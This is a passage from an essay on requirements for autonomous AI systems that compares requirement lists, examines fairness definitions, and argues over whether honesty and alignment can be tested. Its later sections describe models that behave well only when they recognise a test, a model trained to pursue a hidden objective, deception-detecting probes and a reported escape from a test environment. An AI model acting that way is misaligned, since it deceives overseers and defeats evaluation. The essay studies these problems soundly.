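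In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis covers most of the missing requirements by widening performance to "usefulness". This has four parts: functionality (whether the system does what it was built to do), performance (whether it is fast enough), efficiency (whether it uses a reasonable amount of resources) and usability (whether people can interact with it effectively). He also groups requirements by outcome, so that safety and security rule out bad outcomes while usefulness concerns good ones. This resembles Lamport's division into safety and liveness but isn't identical, since arriving on time is a good outcome but formally a safety property.

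Even the wider list omits maintainability. Sifakis holds that all essential properties of traditional systems are behavioural, meaning that an engineer can define them from inputs and outputs alone, but maintainability also depends on how the program is written. Suppose two brake controllers respond identically to every input, but one program has 50 clear lines and the other has 5,000 tangled ones. An engineer might correct a mistake in the first within an hour and need a month for the second. No test of the cars' behaviour would reveal this difference, which matters a great deal once somebody publishes a security hole.

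### Four other lists

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) characterises computing systems by functionality, performance, dependability and security, and cost. A dependable system avoids failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe. In its taxonomy, a system can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. The braking systems in Warsaw failed in the second way. Integrity and availability belong to both dependability and security. If the car's braking threshold changes from 30 metres to 3, for example, the car has lost integrity whether an attacker or a faulty memory chip caused the change.

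The edition of ISO/IEC 25010 that Borg and colleagues used for SMIRK did not include safety among its eight quality characteristics. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), adds safety as a ninth.

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST. One of its chapters, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework describes the first, "valid and reliable", as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for the others. NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

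Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other articles deal with risk management, transparency and human oversight.

| What people want | Sifakis, 2023 | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC | NIST | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does its job. | – | Functionality | Functional suitability | Valid | Accuracy |
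| It keeps doing its job. | – | Reliability, availability | Reliability | Reliable | Robustness |
| It harms nobody. | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safe | – |
| It withstands attackers. | Security | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Security | Secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced | Cybersecurity |
| It is fast and economical. | Performance | Performance, cost | Performance efficiency | – | – |
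| People can operate it. | – | Usability | Interaction capability | – | – |
| Engineers can repair, adapt and combine it. | – | Maintainability, adaptability | Maintainability, flexibility, compatibility | – | – |
| People can understand it and hold somebody to account. | – | – | – | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | – |
| It treats people fairly. | – | – | – | Fair, with harmful bias managed | – |

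The rows match only roughly, but the other four lists all begin with some version of the requirement that the system does its job. NIST's list and Article 15 leave out resource use, probably because a wasteful system mainly hurts its owner. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2024) names 13 properties and then adds "properties yet to be identified". An incomplete list is still a useful checklist, since an engineer who works only from Sifakis's three types could easily forget to plan for the car's repair.

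Article 15 does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets a loan, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, and the European Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes new ones.

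### Fairness as a test case

Fairness appears in only one column of the table, and the word has several meanings. A scheduler, which decides which program a computer runs next, is fair if every waiting program eventually gets a turn. This is a liveness property. Sifakis calls this kind of fairness a technical matter and considers it absurd to describe an unfair scheduler as unethical.

Fairness to people is harder to define. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on car loans. One definition requires that two applications which differ only in the applicant's sex get the same decision. As with the car alarm requirement, two runs are enough to show a violation. A tester can take real applications, change the applicant's sex and compare the decisions, without knowing who deserves a loan. But a program that never receives the applicant's sex passes this test automatically, even if it refuses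 everyone who works part-time, which in many countries would exclude far more women than men.

Another definition, statistical parity, requires equal approval rates for both groups. A single pair of runs cannot refute a claim about rates, so the tester needs a larger sample. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and approval rates near 70%, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The result also depends on who applies. Wing treats statistical parity as a claim about a stated distribution of data, and reports that leading "fair" classifiers are not robust when the data change. She suggests requiring fairness on all data sufficiently similar to the sample, which requires a definition of similarity.

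Exact definitions can also conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A program that approved exactly the people who would repay would make no mistakes, but it would violate parity by approving 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To approve 70% of each group, it would have to refuse at least 100 people in the first group who would repay and approve at least 100 in the second who would not.

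A tester can check whether the bank meets either definition, but no test can determine which one it should meet. That depends on why the groups repay at different rates and whether the bank should make up for past discrimination. Sifakis's view that verdicts on fairness have no objective value therefore holds for choosing a definition, but not for checking whether the bank meets it.

Once fairness is defined in terms of a system's decisions, it fits the formal scheme from the section on security, where any requirement on a set of runs is a hyperproperty. That scheme leaves out only what can't be seen from the runs, such as how tangled a program's code is.

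### Behavioural and cognitive properties

Sifakis thinks that honesty is also invisible in an agent's runs. He calls a property *cognitive* if it depends on how an agent decides, so that nobody can determine it from outward behaviour. Normative properties, in his terms, concern whether an agent's decisions follow its rules, and intent-directed properties concern how it chooses and plans its goals. His formula for a dishonest agent x is

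says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

A system is dishonest when it asserts something it knows is false. Suppose a garage's chatbot tells a customer that her brake pads are worn when they are fine. The same message is dishonest if the chatbot knows the correct measurement, but only mistaken if a mechanic typed in the wrong number.

The formula needs some changes. In the usual logics of knowledge, an agent can know only what is true. A chatbot might conclude that the pads are fine but tell the customer they are worn, when they happen to be worn. Most people would call this dishonest, but it does not count as dishonest under the formula. Replacing "knows" with "believes" fixes this. The formula also wrongly classes a chatbot as dishonest for writing a story full of invented events, and fails to cover one that misleads the customer with a true remark, such as "many cars of this age need new pads".

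A similar formula covers irresponsible action, in which an agent does something it knows its norms forbid. Sifakis adds that an agent is not responsible for a forbidden act if it did not know the act was forbidden. This excuses too much, because drivers who never learned what a red light means are still responsible for driving through it, and under this rule a developer could make an agent blameless by leaving the rules out of its memory.

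The distinction helps sort out some debates about AI ethics. Sifakis mentions a driver who died after Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck. The software failed to meet a safety requirement. Some writers discuss this as an ethical failure of the software, but it did not choose to break a moral rule.

### The argument that alignment is not testable

In 2023, Sifakis called the idea of aligning AI with human values "completely unfounded", on the ground that nobody understands how the human will arises or how people weigh their values. This proves less than he claims. A driving examiner can fail a learner who ignores a pedestrian without having a theory of the human will. By 2025, he had made room for alignment beside the three types. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, added "human-centered properties" for systems such as ChatGPT,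 but held that nobody can validate them objectively. Taken together, his papers give a stronger argument:

1. Tests reach only observables, meaning a system's inputs and outputs.
2. Alignment concerns how an agent decides, which its outputs do not settle.
3. Current AI models do not give testers access to the knowledge and reasoning behind their decisions.

It follows that nobody can establish by testing that a current model is aligned, and that nobody can establish it by inspection instead.

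For the first step, Sifakis relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are so good that people outside believe the person understands Chinese. Sifakis concludes that experiments on behaviour cannot detect understanding.

### People are judged by their conduct too

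The best objection to the first step accepts that tests can only measure what is observable, but denies that this is a special problem for AI. Driving examiners assess learners by watching them drive. Employers, courts and friends also judge honesty mostly by what people say and do, and their conclusions are often reliable.

Sifakis argues that when a person passes a driving test, the examiner can assume they have much that the test doesn't check, such as a mental model of the world, an awareness of other drivers' intentions and the ability to make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. An AI system that passes has shown only that it can produce similar outputs under test conditions. In his 2023 paper, he adds that common sense helps people avoid contradicting themselves. People are also bound by shared rules and suffer if they are punished for breaking them, whereas "it does not make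 sense to put a machine in jail".

The reply gives a good reason to demand more tests of a machine than of a person. But it doesn't show that behavior is the wrong kind of evidence, because examiners' assumptions about people come largely from watching how other people behave. Testers can also erase a program's memory and repeat the same scene a thousand times with small changes, which they can't do with a learner driver. But wrongly passing a program may put the same fault in a million cars, rather than just one bad driver on the road.

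A court can still punish the manufacturer with a fine, which gives the company a reason to build careful cars. But the threat of a fine does not motivate the car itself to drive carefully in a situation the company never considered.

### Defining alignment by behaviour

Developers can avoid the second step by defining alignment differently. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines it as making AI "meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Developers can test behaviour by giving an agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule. One violation refutes the claim that the agent always keeps the rule. Similarly, the break-in at Hugging Face refuted any claim that OpenAI's models stay inside their test environment, whatever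 went on inside the models.

Sifakis replies that such tests add an interpretation to the observed behaviour. A self-driving car that has to choose between hitting one person and hitting five may steer at random, or may fail to detect that it has a choice. When a chatbot makes racist remarks, he sees a safety violation rather than a deliberate breach of ethics. He would probably say that developers who test alignment by behaviour are actually testing safety and usefulness.

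That is partly a dispute about words, but how an agent decides also matters in practice. An agent that follows a rule only when it recognises a test can have the same test record as one that always follows it, so testers need a reason beyond that record to expect the agent to behave the same way after release. Song and colleagues warn that even simple details of experimental design can greatly change the results when evaluating an AI system's values.

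A behavioural definition therefore puts alignment in much the same position as safety, where tests can refute a "never" but cannot establish it.

### Reading a model's internal states

The third step has become less certain as researchers have learned to read some of what happens inside language models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers a model computed internally while it produced honest and deceptive text, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their test scenarios.

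Examining a model's internals can also reveal an aim that conversation does not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams owed their result partly to searching the training data.

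These methods are far from reliable at detecting lies. As with rare obstacles, most alarms are false when deception is rare. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, fewer than one in ten of the probe's alarms would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Sifakis argues that validating cognitive properties requires access to an agent's knowledge and reasoning, which he considers extremely difficult, if not impossible, at present. He would probably say that the probes detect a statistical sign of deception, which someone still has to interpret, and do not list what the model knows. He proposes instead that an agent store its goals, norms and knowledge explicitly in a knowledge base, where an inspector could look up whether "knows(x, ¬p)" holds.

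His design has a similar problem. An entry that forbids lying shows what the agent's developers wrote down, but the inspector also has to know that the agent's decisions depend on it. If a neural network interprets the customer's messages or composes the replies, it may use information that is never recorded in the knowledge base.

Sifakis accepts that developers can build in rules against lying or driving through red lights, and he classes any breach as a safety failure. For the garage, such a rule might be "the chatbot never calls a part worn if the latest measurement on file is within the limit". A tester needs only the conversation and the file to find a violation. But if the chatbot concludes from a customer's photograph that her brake pads are fine and tells her they are worn, it breaks the rule only if the latest measurement on file is within the limit.
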